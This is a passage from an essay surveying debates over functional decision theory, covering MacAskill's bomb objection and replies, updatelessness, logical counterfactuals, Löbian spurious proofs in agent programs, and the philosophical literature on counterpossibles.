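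The case resembles Schwarz's $1 blackmail letter, but the loss is greater and the victim is alone, so she cannot be protecting her reputation or deterring anyone. MacAskill thought FDT's advice here was much less plausible than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

MacAskill thinks FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. Some Bayesians hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that people can be certain of their evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

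Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out some choices that many people approve of. In Parfit's hitchhiker, someone who has reached the city knows that if she pays the driver she will lose $1,000 and gain nothing, so under the principle she should not pay. Stuart Armstrong made this point in the comments and concluded that the principle was not very sound.

A philosopher could still treat the two cases differently, paying the driver but refusing to take Left when it contains the bomb. People who pay the driver are usually alive because they are the kind of people who pay. Someone who takes Left with a bomb in it has gained nothing from being the kind of person who would, because the predictor misjudged her. But neither theory allows this compromise, since FDT requires both paying and taking Left, and Guaranteed Payoffs forbids both.

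In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a case in which the sacrifice does come with a benefit. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. An FDT agent probably wakes up, lives for thirty years and then cuts off her leg. Her disposition helped her, and the predictor made no mistake. The blogger still thinks it is crazy to cut off your leg to make it more likely that you are awake when you already are.

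### A lost bet

Demski had commented on a draft of the critique, and replied again when MacAskill posted it. According to Demski, FDT agents do best when we calculate expected utility from the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone has seen a bomb. By that measure, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who takes Left does better than someone who takes Right. To an FDT theorist, MacAskill's objection sounds like the complaint of a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

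A MIRI staff member who had edited "Cheating Death in Damascus" compared the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that then crashed. Neither comparison quite fits, because the gambler has already placed the bet and the passengers have already boarded, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live.

The same staff member had a better example about that kind of gambler. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, $2 of hers against $1 of yours. If you call it correctly, you may demand the $2, and if you call it wrongly, you may pay the $1 or back out. The predictor honours your demand only if she predicted that you would have paid after losing. You call heads, and the coin lands tails.

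You are now certain that paying will cost you $1 and bring you nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs tells you to back out. But people who back out cannot collect when they win, so the bet is worth nothing to them. To people who pay, it is worth

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

The staff member objected that Guaranteed Payoffs stops you from cooperating with yourself across different outcomes. The bet has the structure of counterfactual mugging, but with ordinary stakes, and most people think they should pay when they lose a bet. The example shows that someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs will miss out on good bets unless she can bind herself. MacAskill could accept this, because he thinks it can be best to be a person who sometimes acts irrationally. FDT considers every possible outcome, not only what your act leads to. The staff member admitted that this step needs a justification and that the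 case for it had not been as compelling as it should be.

MacAskill had a second argument against judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He claimed that FDT would wrongly recommend avocado, because avocado would be best by your earlier beliefs. Demski answered that an agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do for each thing she might learn. Even by your earlier beliefs, "have whichever I turn out to like" is better than "have avocado regardless". Demski is right, for the same reason that Dai's updateless AI could learn from the balls it drew from an urn.

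Demski then proposed a rule that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting agents into the situation. If MacAskill had described only a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, an FDT agent would take Right. CDT and EDT agents see no difference between that problem and his, since the predictor has already acted. FDT agents think the predictor changes the problem, because the explanation of how the bomb got there includes all the cases in which there is no bomb. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as the same problem, and Demski's rule will appeal mainly to people who already think that how an agent got into a situation matters.

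Another commenter suspected that the tiny probability was distorting people's judgement. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they take far larger risks every day. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100. It is easier to imagine a sensible person paying the fine, although someone who has seen it in the box can still save $900 by taking Right.

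### What the simulated person sees

The predictor simulates you, but MacAskill does not say what the simulated person sees, and Dai pointed out that this matters. If the simulated person sees an empty Left box, she will take it, so the predictor should have left it empty. A bomb then means that the predictor has made its one mistake. What you do when you see a bomb doesn't affect what the simulated person did, so under UDT you should take Right, which is also the intuitive choice.

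If the simulated person sees a bomb, you might be her. Armstrong thought you should then take Left. If you are someone who takes Left, the simulated person always sees a bomb and the real person sees one only once in a trillion trillion times, so you are almost certainly the simulated one.

Dai noticed that this depends on caring about the real person's $100. If you care only about yourself, you should take Right. Left will kill you if you are real, and if you are the simulation, you will stop existing as soon as you choose, whichever you pick. UDT cannot give this answer, because it has no place for indexical values. Dai therefore granted that a version of the bomb argument works, at least against applying UDT to humans. He did not see a problem for an AI, since there seems to be no reason to build one that is selfish in this way.

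Another participant objected that even a selfish person would bind herself to Left if she could do so before opening her eyes. Dai answered that she could say she had not bound herself, and that he did not know how to reply to her unless someone could show that such selfish values are wrong. This concession matters because Dai invented UDT, and because most people probably do care about themselves in this way.

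### Which predictors run your algorithm?

MacAskill's other objections are about when a prediction depends on your decision function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might look only at your nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might go by how you acted in the past, or paint a box your favourite colour because she knows you will struggle not to pick it. None of these predictors runs anything like your algorithm, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent will treat their predictions as mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks the great majority of possible predictors are like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the intuition that you should one-box was supposed to motivate FDT.

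Several commenters accepted the verdict about nationality and denied that it was embarrassing. MIRI's staff member said you should take both boxes if the predictor uses features you cannot control. Another reader thought EDT might agree. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no one English, an English player who knows this cannot win the million, so taking one box is no longer evidence that the money is there. "Cheating Death in Damascus" gives the same advice to its blue-eyed player.

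A predictor who has studied your past choices is a harder case. Those choices presumably came from much the same way of deciding you use now, but she has not copied it. Demski was sympathetic to the worry that FDT takes both boxes too often, and wanted a future version to handle more of these predictors. Even a prediction based on nationality might depend somewhat on how you decide. Suppose you are a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If we suppose you decide differently, perhaps we should suppose the rest of that 10% do too.

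The next objection is that tiny physical changes can reverse FDT's advice. In one case, a process in the body, like the smoking lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes there to be money in it. An FDT agent takes both boxes. In a second case, the process works through another person, who examines you, sees that the process will make you take one box, and puts the money there. MacAskill presumes that an FDT agent would now take only one. Between these cases are others in which the person understands less and less of what they are doing, or the process becomes gradually more like a person. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must switch the advice.

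The MIRI staff member argued that the second person makes no difference, because the process still comes before your decision. He and Demski also replied that any theory's advice can switch suddenly. For example, if one of two hotels slowly raises its price, at some point you will choose the other.

But at that point the two hotels are about equally good, so it hardly matters which you choose. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, taking one box and taking both are equally good when supposing that you take one box raises the chance of a million dollars by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1,000. If dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume for imperfect predictors, FDT's advice can switch at that point, and the comparison with hotels is fair. If a process either runs your algorithm or does not, the value of taking one box could jump by hundreds of thousands of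 dollars. Nobody has worked out degrees of dependence well enough to say which happens in MacAskill's series.

His last objection of this kind is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign also means "negative" there, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, which is a different algorithm. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical objects, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to read them. Whether Newcomb's predictor runs your algorithm would then also depend on an arbitrary choice.

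Armstrong replied that the calculators' outputs correspond one to one, and that this is all FDT needs. If you say "two-box" and your simulation says "deux boîtes", you can still compare the results if you both choose two boxes with the results if you both choose one. He would interpret the outputs in whichever way is relevant to the payoffs, and ignore differences in speed or power consumption.

This deals with reversed signs, but MacAskill had also raised the opposite problem, that there may be too many correspondences between algorithms and physical systems. On most accounts of computation, one physical system runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match your decision function under some mapping, then supposing that you decided differently would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski called this a big challenge, but thought we need an account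 of which computations are occurring even outside decision theory, for example to say which systems are suffering.

Bentham's Bulldog adds an argument that does not depend on these puzzles. One predictor checks for a gene that is a 99.9% accurate sign of two-boxing, and another runs a simulation of you that is also 99.9% accurate. They are wrong about exactly the same people, so they always make the same prediction. An FDT agent takes both boxes from the first and one box from the second. If both predictors send a signal, and the first signal to arrive determines what goes into the box, then an FDT agent's choice depends on which signal arrives first, which seems absurd.

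This is a good argument for EDT, but the blogger thinks CDT is probably correct, and CDT draws a similar distinction. A CDT agent takes a prize into account if it depends on her act, but not if it depends on a gene that always goes with the act, even though the same people win in both cases. Anyone who distinguishes control from correlation will sometimes have to treat two perfectly matched signals differently.

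### Good acts and good characters

MacAskill's own proposal starts from a distinction, common in moral philosophy, between a "criterion of rightness", which states what makes an act right, and a "decision procedure", which is a method for choosing. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but someone who thought only about checkmate would play worse than someone who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but that people who try to calculate this all the time do less good than people who keep their promises.

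MacAskill could not tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT as a criterion or as a procedure. They often seemed to him to be asking which procedure would leave an agent best off over her life. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so he concluded that FDT "is not playing the same game". He also doubted that FDT would be the best procedure, because which procedure is best depends on what the world is like. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow any other procedure. For people and computers with limited time, the best procedure would probably be a messy collection of shortcuts.

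His alternative is to apply one theory to everything we can evaluate. On global CDT, his favoured version, the right act is the one with the best expected effects, and the same goes for the right character, rule and procedure. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person you are. Some philosophers call such behaviour "rational irrationality", but MacAskill thinks this conflates the act, which is irrational, with the disposition, which is rational.

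Demski replied that one thing we can evaluate is an algorithm's output for given inputs, and that by this standard "Left" is the best output in the bomb case. Demski also thought that separating the levels avoids FDT's main argument, which is that the levels ought to agree, so that the best procedures follow the best policies and the best policies pick the best acts. Gauthier had argued for the same agreement when he claimed that acts arising from a rational disposition are themselves rational.

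Global CDT also considers only causal effects, as CDT does. If the predictor made her prediction before you had any say in your character, changing your character now cannot affect it, so global CDT gives you no reason to become a person who takes Left. It matches FDT's advice only where the character you acquire can still affect the prediction.

### Do the two groups ask different questions?

MacAskill's remark about different games suggests that the groups may not really disagree. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin, excerpted on LessWrong as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*. He finds people in both groups uncertain about whether to count causes or evidence. He thinks the groups' dispute over updatelessness is mostly about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right". He expects them to agree about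 how to build an AI, because causal decision theorists would not recommend building one that follows CDT, though he admits that philosophers do not think much about that question.

Christiano mentions one possible disagreement about facts. When he imagines standing at the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker, he is open to the idea that he is really inside the head of someone reasoning about him. That makes it easier to pay, but it is a view about minds that a philosopher could reject without discussing decision theory.

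Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019, Buck Shlegeris, then doing research and outreach at MIRI, suspected that Christiano was being too generous to philosophers. He had read MacAskill and Schwarz and was unpersuaded, though he thought Schwarz's complaints about neglected literature were probably legitimate. He thought that decision theorists care less about what to write down to get good outcomes from an intelligent agent you were creating, and wondered whether sceptics would agree that nobody should build a CDT agent.

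A participant sympathetic to CDT answered that they agreed, and that the few other CDT supporters they knew probably did too. The sample is tiny, but it fits the argument that a CDT agent would choose to build something other than a CDT agent. The participant added that a theory can recommend that people follow a different theory and still be true. Many philosophers think utilitarianism is like this, and they do not usually count that as a refutation of it.

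A defender of FDT replied that the same standard of good decisions should apply to a brain and to a computer, just as the same arithmetic does. If someone could copy human minds into software, people would face their own twins in real Prisoner's Dilemmas, and whether they followed CDT would matter a great deal. The defender also saw a serious fault in CDT, which is that its followers would want to abandon it. The participant who favoured CDT thought that recommending an act that is certain to make things worse, as FDT does with the bomb, was a worse fault. This participant called that judgment an intuition and had no further argument for it.

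That exchange comes close to the real disagreement, which is about more than the meaning of a word. Kollin distinguishes asking whether an updateless policy is rational from asking whether to build agents that follow one. The distinction helps locate the disagreement, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to answer both questions. They subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" and presented their rule as "the normative principle for action". *Cheating Death in Damascus* offers FDT to philosophers as a theory of rational action that rivals EDT and CDT. Bentham's Bulldog fairly complains that people who only want to know how to program an AI should not claim to have improved on the philosophers' theories, but few defenders of FDT have limited themselves to that question.

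*Coherent Care* distinguishes three purposes a decision theory might have: giving good advice to someone facing a choice, guiding the design of decision procedures, and describing agency as we find it in the world. Demski connects the second purpose with AI, but uses the third to argue that the theories really conflict. On this view, an agent is a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose, so a theory that judges each decision alone leaves out part of what makes it an agent's decision. A philosopher can accept this as a description of agents and still ask what someone looking at a bomb has reason to do.

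### "Commitment theory"

In July 2026 a forum member proposed ending the dispute by renaming the alignment work "commitment theory", the study of which choices we should bind ourselves to in advance, even if they will be irrational when the time comes. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational. The member asks readers to make a single "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People who make it would act as FDT recommends without having to believe that burning to death in the bomb case is rational.

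The author acknowledges that the idea is close to resolute choice and to Meacham's cohesive decision theory. The main difference from Meacham's theory is that the author doesn't call the resulting acts rational. The author gives the example of someone who has made the commitment, finds the bomb, weeps, paces for an hour and then takes Left out of loyalty to their past self.

This person can apparently still take the other box, so the commitment has not bound her. She has to decide whether to keep it, and Guaranteed Payoffs and FDT conflict again over that decision. If she could not take Right, there would be no choice for either theory to evaluate.

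Dai did not want to give up the word "rational". He thought settling its meaning mattered more than making the recommendations easier to accept. He also thought there might be a better account on which we should always do what is rational, and did not want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational until that had been ruled out. The author largely agreed. The new name was meant as a way to start conversations with sceptics, and the author expected it to fail in the end because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

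The new name also leaves some disagreement about what to commit to. A follower of CDT has a reason to make the commitment only for predictions that come later. The author replies that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet been predicting them in enough detail. It could matter more for an engineer. Suppose a predictor who is almost never wrong has already predicted what program an engineer will write, and has prepared the boxes to match. An engineer who follows CDT and one who follows FDT will disagree here, even if both are asking only what to build. The first will write a program that takes Right if it finds a bomb, because nothing she writes can change what is in the box. The second will write one that takes Left even then, because she treats the prediction as depending on what she decides to write.

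## Supposing that a calculation had come out differently

In the bomb case, an FDT agent supposes first that her decision function outputs "Left" and then that it outputs "Right". A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so one of these suppositions is always impossible. If her function outputs "Left", it could not have output "Right", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equaled 7337. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and alignment researchers usually call it a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of these conditionals.

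### Why an impossible supposition causes trouble

To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and draws consequences until she reaches a contradiction. She accepts "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows mathematically from A. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that FDT cannot work if its agents suppose things this way, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

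To see why, take an agent whose function outputs one-boxing. The statement "either the function outputs one-boxing or box B contains a round square" is then true, because its first half is true. If she now supposes that the function does not output one-boxing, the first half is false, so box B would have to contain a round square. She could prove in the same way that box B would be empty, and also that it would hold a million dollars, so the supposition gives her no guidance.

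Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's revised beliefs would break the laws of probability. While supposing that her function outputs two-boxing, she should stay certain of elementary arithmetic, because if she were unsure whether 0 = 1 she could not calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic entails that the function outputs one-boxing. She would then be certain of some claims and also certain that a consequence of them is false, which the laws of probability rule out. Expected utility is defined using probabilities, so she could not calculate it from these beliefs.

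He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem may hold fixed its answers to all the others. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

MacAskill adds that a world with different arithmetic would not resemble ours. The agent wants to suppose that one output is different while the boxes, the predictor and the money stay the same, and it is hard to see what would justify this.

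Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. FDT agents need only a small part of this ability. They must work out how a predictor's forecast would change if their function had a different output, and people are fairly good at questions like that.

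The comparison with mathematicians helps only partly. Ordinary probabilities can represent a mathematician's uncertainty about whether a conjecture is true, but an agent who has already worked out what her function will output has no uncertainty about it to represent.

### The program that takes $5

Alignment researchers ran into this as a programming problem. An agent that knows from its own code whether it will take a $5 or a $10 bill cannot compare the two by conditional probabilities. A programmer might instead have the agent search for proofs about what each act would lead to, as in a program that Demski and Garrabrant describe.

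The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent receives whichever bill it takes. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

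The argument concerns one statement, P: "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent will eventually find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
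4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
6. A proof of P therefore exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no error. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the money brings nothing, and this statement is true only because the agent rejects the money. Thinking longer will not help, since that is how the agent found the proof.

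They admit that this program is slightly rigged, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof. A fairer program would accept a proof favouring either option, trying short proofs first. It takes the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone replaces the world with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, and the agent may take the $5 again.

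Uncertainty is not a reliable remedy either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Another remedy is to make the agent experiment, so that it learns what each act leads to. The agent must be unable to foresee its experiments, and one way to arrange this is a rule that it does something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next act.

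Experiments can mislead the agent, though. Suppose it applies to be a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might fail to predict a theft that happens only as a rare experiment, or might not think it worth punishing, so the agent could learn that stealing benefits it. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole routinely.

People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." This prediction is odd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. The program's equally odd prediction about the $10 leads it to take the $5, so the prediction is never tested.

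### Two attempts from 2015

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) presented this as the main obstacle to an exact statement of UDT in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, the conference version of their report on idealised decision theory. The paper's title uses the philosophers' word "counterpossible". Soares and Fallenstein argue that some counterpossibles seem perfectly sensible. For example, we can imagine how internet security would collapse if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. That conditional would apparently remain reasonable even after someone proved that P is not equal to NP.

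One of their attempts uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm, as TDT does. But somebody has to draw the graph, and a world described molecule by molecule does not come with its algorithms labelled. A copy of the agent might also be written in a different programming language. Finding exact copies would not be enough, because an opponent might do the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might act on a rough model of the agent without containing its code.

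Their other attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. It models the world as a program that contains the agent, so the agent can look for proofs about how the world would turn out. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each available act to see whether Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that the act leads to that outcome. It performs the first act for which there is such a proof.

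In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, the agent's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent finds no proof that it can get 3, because its twin will match whatever it does. It moves on to 2, proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because the proof already accounts for them.

The method fails when we use it to judge other programs. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and a program always chooses Low. Arithmetic proves that this program does not choose Medium, so "if it chooses Medium, the outcome is 3" counts as true. If the search tries Medium before High, it will return Medium as the best act.

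The agent is safer when it judges itself. Suppose one could prove in arithmetic that the agent would not perform some act. One could then also prove that the act led to the best outcome, and the agent would perform either that act, which is a contradiction, or another act for which it had found such a proof. So it gets the best outcome that it can prove it will get. In the program with the two bills, by contrast, a false "if" part can make the rejected act look worthless, so the program never tries that act and nothing contradicts the proof.

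To get this safety, the agent needs to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can always determine, and the method has little to offer when outcomes depend on chance. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a person and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The person reasons that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so its greater ability to predict leaves it with less money.

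They acknowledged that questions remained. If an algorithm gave an output that logic rules out, which laws of logic would it break, and what would happen to other algorithms? They were not sure that these questions have answers, but they thought a theory of logical uncertainty might clarify them.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

MIRI researchers published a theory of that kind, called logical induction, in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them with more computation. It did not settle what an agent should suppose about its own acts. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent may want to commit, before working out some mathematical fact, to an act it knows it will not choose afterwards. This resembles counterfactual mugging, with a calculation in place of the coin flip.

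The agent would have to keep giving some probability to mathematical claims it has since refuted in order to handle this version the way UDT handles the coin version. *Open problem* asks for a computable set of starting probabilities that would make this work, and says it is unclear how to be updateless about logical facts.

Forum members disagreed about how much was left to solve. In December 2018, one member asked *What are some concrete problems about logical counterfactuals?* The member knew of only one, the choice between $5 and $10, and thought it was solved by programs that cause a paradox if they ever discover their own output. The reply listed several more, including bargaining, coordination games, counterfactual mugging and Troll Bridge, in which an agent uses Löb's theorem to conclude that it should not cross a bridge that would have held.

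A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, concludes that an agent should expect the same things on supposing an act as it would on learning of the act, which is EDT's view. The author finds EDT's behaviour in Troll Bridge silly and worrying, and so proposes calculating the two expectations separately, so that they agree in real situations but can differ in hypothetical ones. The author had not yet constructed a method that does this.

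The problem is still open, and Demski's *Coherent Care* did not settle it in 2026. In a LessWrong discussion titled *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai observed that it is unclear what metaphysics makes sense for logical counterfactuals.

The post's author suggested avoiding impossible worlds altogether. Suppose Omega asks you for money because the twentieth digit of pi is even. Checking the digit takes time, so when you choose, you might be in a world where the digit is odd and you wrongly believe it is even, which involves no impossible arithmetic.

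Another participant answered by quoting Martín Soto, who wrote a draft report on this subject in 2023. With an ordinary coin, Omega can simulate you and show you the other side. With a digit of pi, you might do the calculation in your head and notice that Omega is lying. To prevent this, Omega would have to tamper with part of your thinking, and Soto says there is no principled way to identify which part of a computation works out the digit. The post's author thought this made the idea hard to implement but saw no philosophical objection to it.

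### Philosophers on impossible suppositions

Philosophers had been studying such conditionals for other reasons. In the standard theory, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the theory counts the conditional as true whatever B is. Williamson illustrates this in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is". Both come out true, since whales presumably could not have been fish.

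The agent with the two bills went wrong because it used the "if" of formal logic, which philosophers had long since given up as an account of what would happen. But the standard theory would not have fixed the problem. For an agent that can prove it will take the $5, taking the $10 is logically impossible, so the standard theory also makes every conditional about taking the $10 true by default. Demski and Garrabrant note that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

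Some philosophers accept that all counterpossibles are true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) reports that Williamson defends this view because it preserves a strong logic. Others think the view is plainly wrong. For example, Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false.

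The best-known way to respect that difference is to add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Daniel Nolan did this in 1997 and proposed that every possible world is more like ours than any impossible world is. Ordinary conditionals then work as before, because the nearest relevant worlds are still possible.

Huang and Wen divide impossible worlds further. Some break a necessity of nature or essence but still obey logic, so we can say that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal. In others logic fails, and the truth of one sentence doesn't settle the truth of any other. Applied to FDT, this division brings back Schwarz's dilemma. If the agent keeps all the axioms of arithmetic when she supposes that her function has a different output, she is supposing a world where logic fails, and nothing follows from her supposition. If she gives up an axiom, logic still holds, but she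 has to say how much of the rest of arithmetic she has lost.

Another group of theories, by Jonathan Schaffer, Alastair Wilson and others, extends causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. Yudkowsky's calculator graphs of 2010 used much the same device, some six years before Schaffer's paper. A third approach, developed by Alexander Kocurek and others, treats counterpossibles as shifts in what words mean. Maciej Sendłak has proposed a new theory that handles possible and impossible suppositions in the same way, according to the University of Warsaw's research site, Serwis Naukowy UW.

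### Two meanings of "my algorithm"

Kocurek connected this literature to FDT in a conference paper published in December 2024. He had already surveyed the field in *Counterpossibles*, which explains that standard theories make these conditionals trivially true, although philosophers rely on them in debates about causation, mathematics and God. He supports CDT and finds some of FDT's advice very counterintuitive, but the 2024 paper grants FDT's verdicts and asks only whether the theory can be made to work.

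He writes FDT as

FDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s || argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s)

Δ is the decision problem, and δ is the function that represents the agent's algorithm and gives each option *x* a value. "Argmax" picks the option with the highest value. P(s || …) is the probability that state *s* would have if what follows the double bar were true. CDT uses the same formula but puts the act *a* itself after the double bar, so the theories differ only in what the agent supposes.

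The supposition is impossible if δ names one fixed function, the one the agent actually uses. But "my algorithm" can also mean whichever algorithm I have, just as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. On that reading, "my algorithm recommends one box" could have been true, since I might have had a different algorithm. If I had, a predictor who studied me would have noticed, so one-boxing is still the better choice.

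Kocurek thinks this reading also gives the advice FDT's supporters want in the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, and that it suits people better. Most of us do not know what function describes our decisions, so we have no reason to ask what would happen if that function had a different output. Schwarz had similarly proposed in his report that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. He could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares preferred that she suppose a mathematical falsehood.

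Part of the reason is probably that other agents can compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, and reject the idea because she would also have to imagine that everyone who had predicted her actual function had predicted something else. Kocurek's reading handles this when the predictor studied her in person. It does less well with another case Yudkowsky and Soares mention, in which two distant species develop the same decision theory independently. If I had used a different algorithm, the other species would still have used its own. So the possible supposition gives me no reason to cooperate with them, whereas FDT in its original form does.

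Kocurek says the impossible supposition is needed exactly when the agent is certain that she would still be running the same function even if her algorithm had recommended something else. A person might become certain of this after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming thoroughly convinced of a decision theory. An AI that can read its source code might be certain from the start, and FDT was meant for such agents. He notes that this certainty conflicts with Nolan's rule that any possible world is more like ours than any impossible one. Under that rule, a world where the agent has a different algorithm is more like ours than a world where her actual algorithm breaks the laws of mathematics, because only the first is possible.

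For these agents, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about probabilities by separating two uses of words like "not" and "and". Suppose an agent imagines that a claim A is both true and not true. She seems to give probability 1 to A and also to "not A", although the two probabilities should add up to 1. But the "not" in her thought may differ from the "not" that the theorist describing her uses to state the laws of probability. If we write hers as ¬ and the theorist's as −, she can be certain of "A and ¬A" while giving "A and −A" probability zero. Her beliefs then obey the laws as the theorist states them.

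This answers the charge that an impossible supposition must destroy the agent's probabilities, but it does not tell her what those probabilities should be. Kocurek proposes that she pair each alternative interpretation of her words with a possible world, then check whether the "then" part is true in the pairs that make the "if" part true. He and Ethan Jerzak had shown that this method gives simple conditionals the same logic as impossible worlds do.

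A natural objection is that changing what words mean does not move money between boxes. For FDT to recommend one-boxing, the agent must pair "my function outputs one-boxing" with worlds where box B is full, and the meanings of the words don't require that pairing. Kocurek grants that there are a vast number of reinterpretations, that context determines which are reasonable, and that in this sense the problem remains. He suggests that AI systems could learn by trial which dependences to assume. They would then need experience of acts they do not normally choose, and the security guard case shows how such experience can mislead.

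### Borrowed words and unused tools

Philosophers could offer theories on which "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" can be false even when taking the $10 is impossible, and alignment researchers could offer short programs that show exactly how a bad account of "if" leads to a bad choice. The philosophers' theories alone would not have fixed those programs, because they usually assume a ranking of worlds by similarity or a graph of what depends on what, and a program needs some way to get these.

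Alignment researchers borrowed vocabulary from the philosophical literature on counterpossibles and cited it, but built little on it. Soares and Fallenstein quote the philosopher Daniel Cohen's remark that the problem of counterpossibles "remains very near the center of philosophy", but develop their own methods from graphs and proof searches. Yudkowsky and Soares refer readers to Cohen, Lewis, Brogaard and Salerno and others, and leave open how the agent should identify what depends on what. An essay apparently by Soto, *On the use of impossible worlds*, examines the philosopher Graham Priest's defence of such worlds, so at least one person working on logical updatelessness seems to have read this literature closely.

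In the other direction, Kocurek cites Soares and Fallenstein for the point that an AI may have access to its own source code. He does not discuss Löb's theorem or spurious proofs, although both can cause problems for an AI that knows its own code.

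## Formal work by authors who belong to both groups

Academic readers of FDT have mostly complained that it is too vague to assess or that its advice is hard to believe. A few researchers with ties to both groups avoided these complaints by publishing results that readers can check without accepting a new theory. Caspar Oesterheld took part in most of this work. He studied for his doctorate at Duke University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and he published his papers in journals and discussed them on the alignment forums. By 2026 he was at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

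### A dollar for a box that is probably empty

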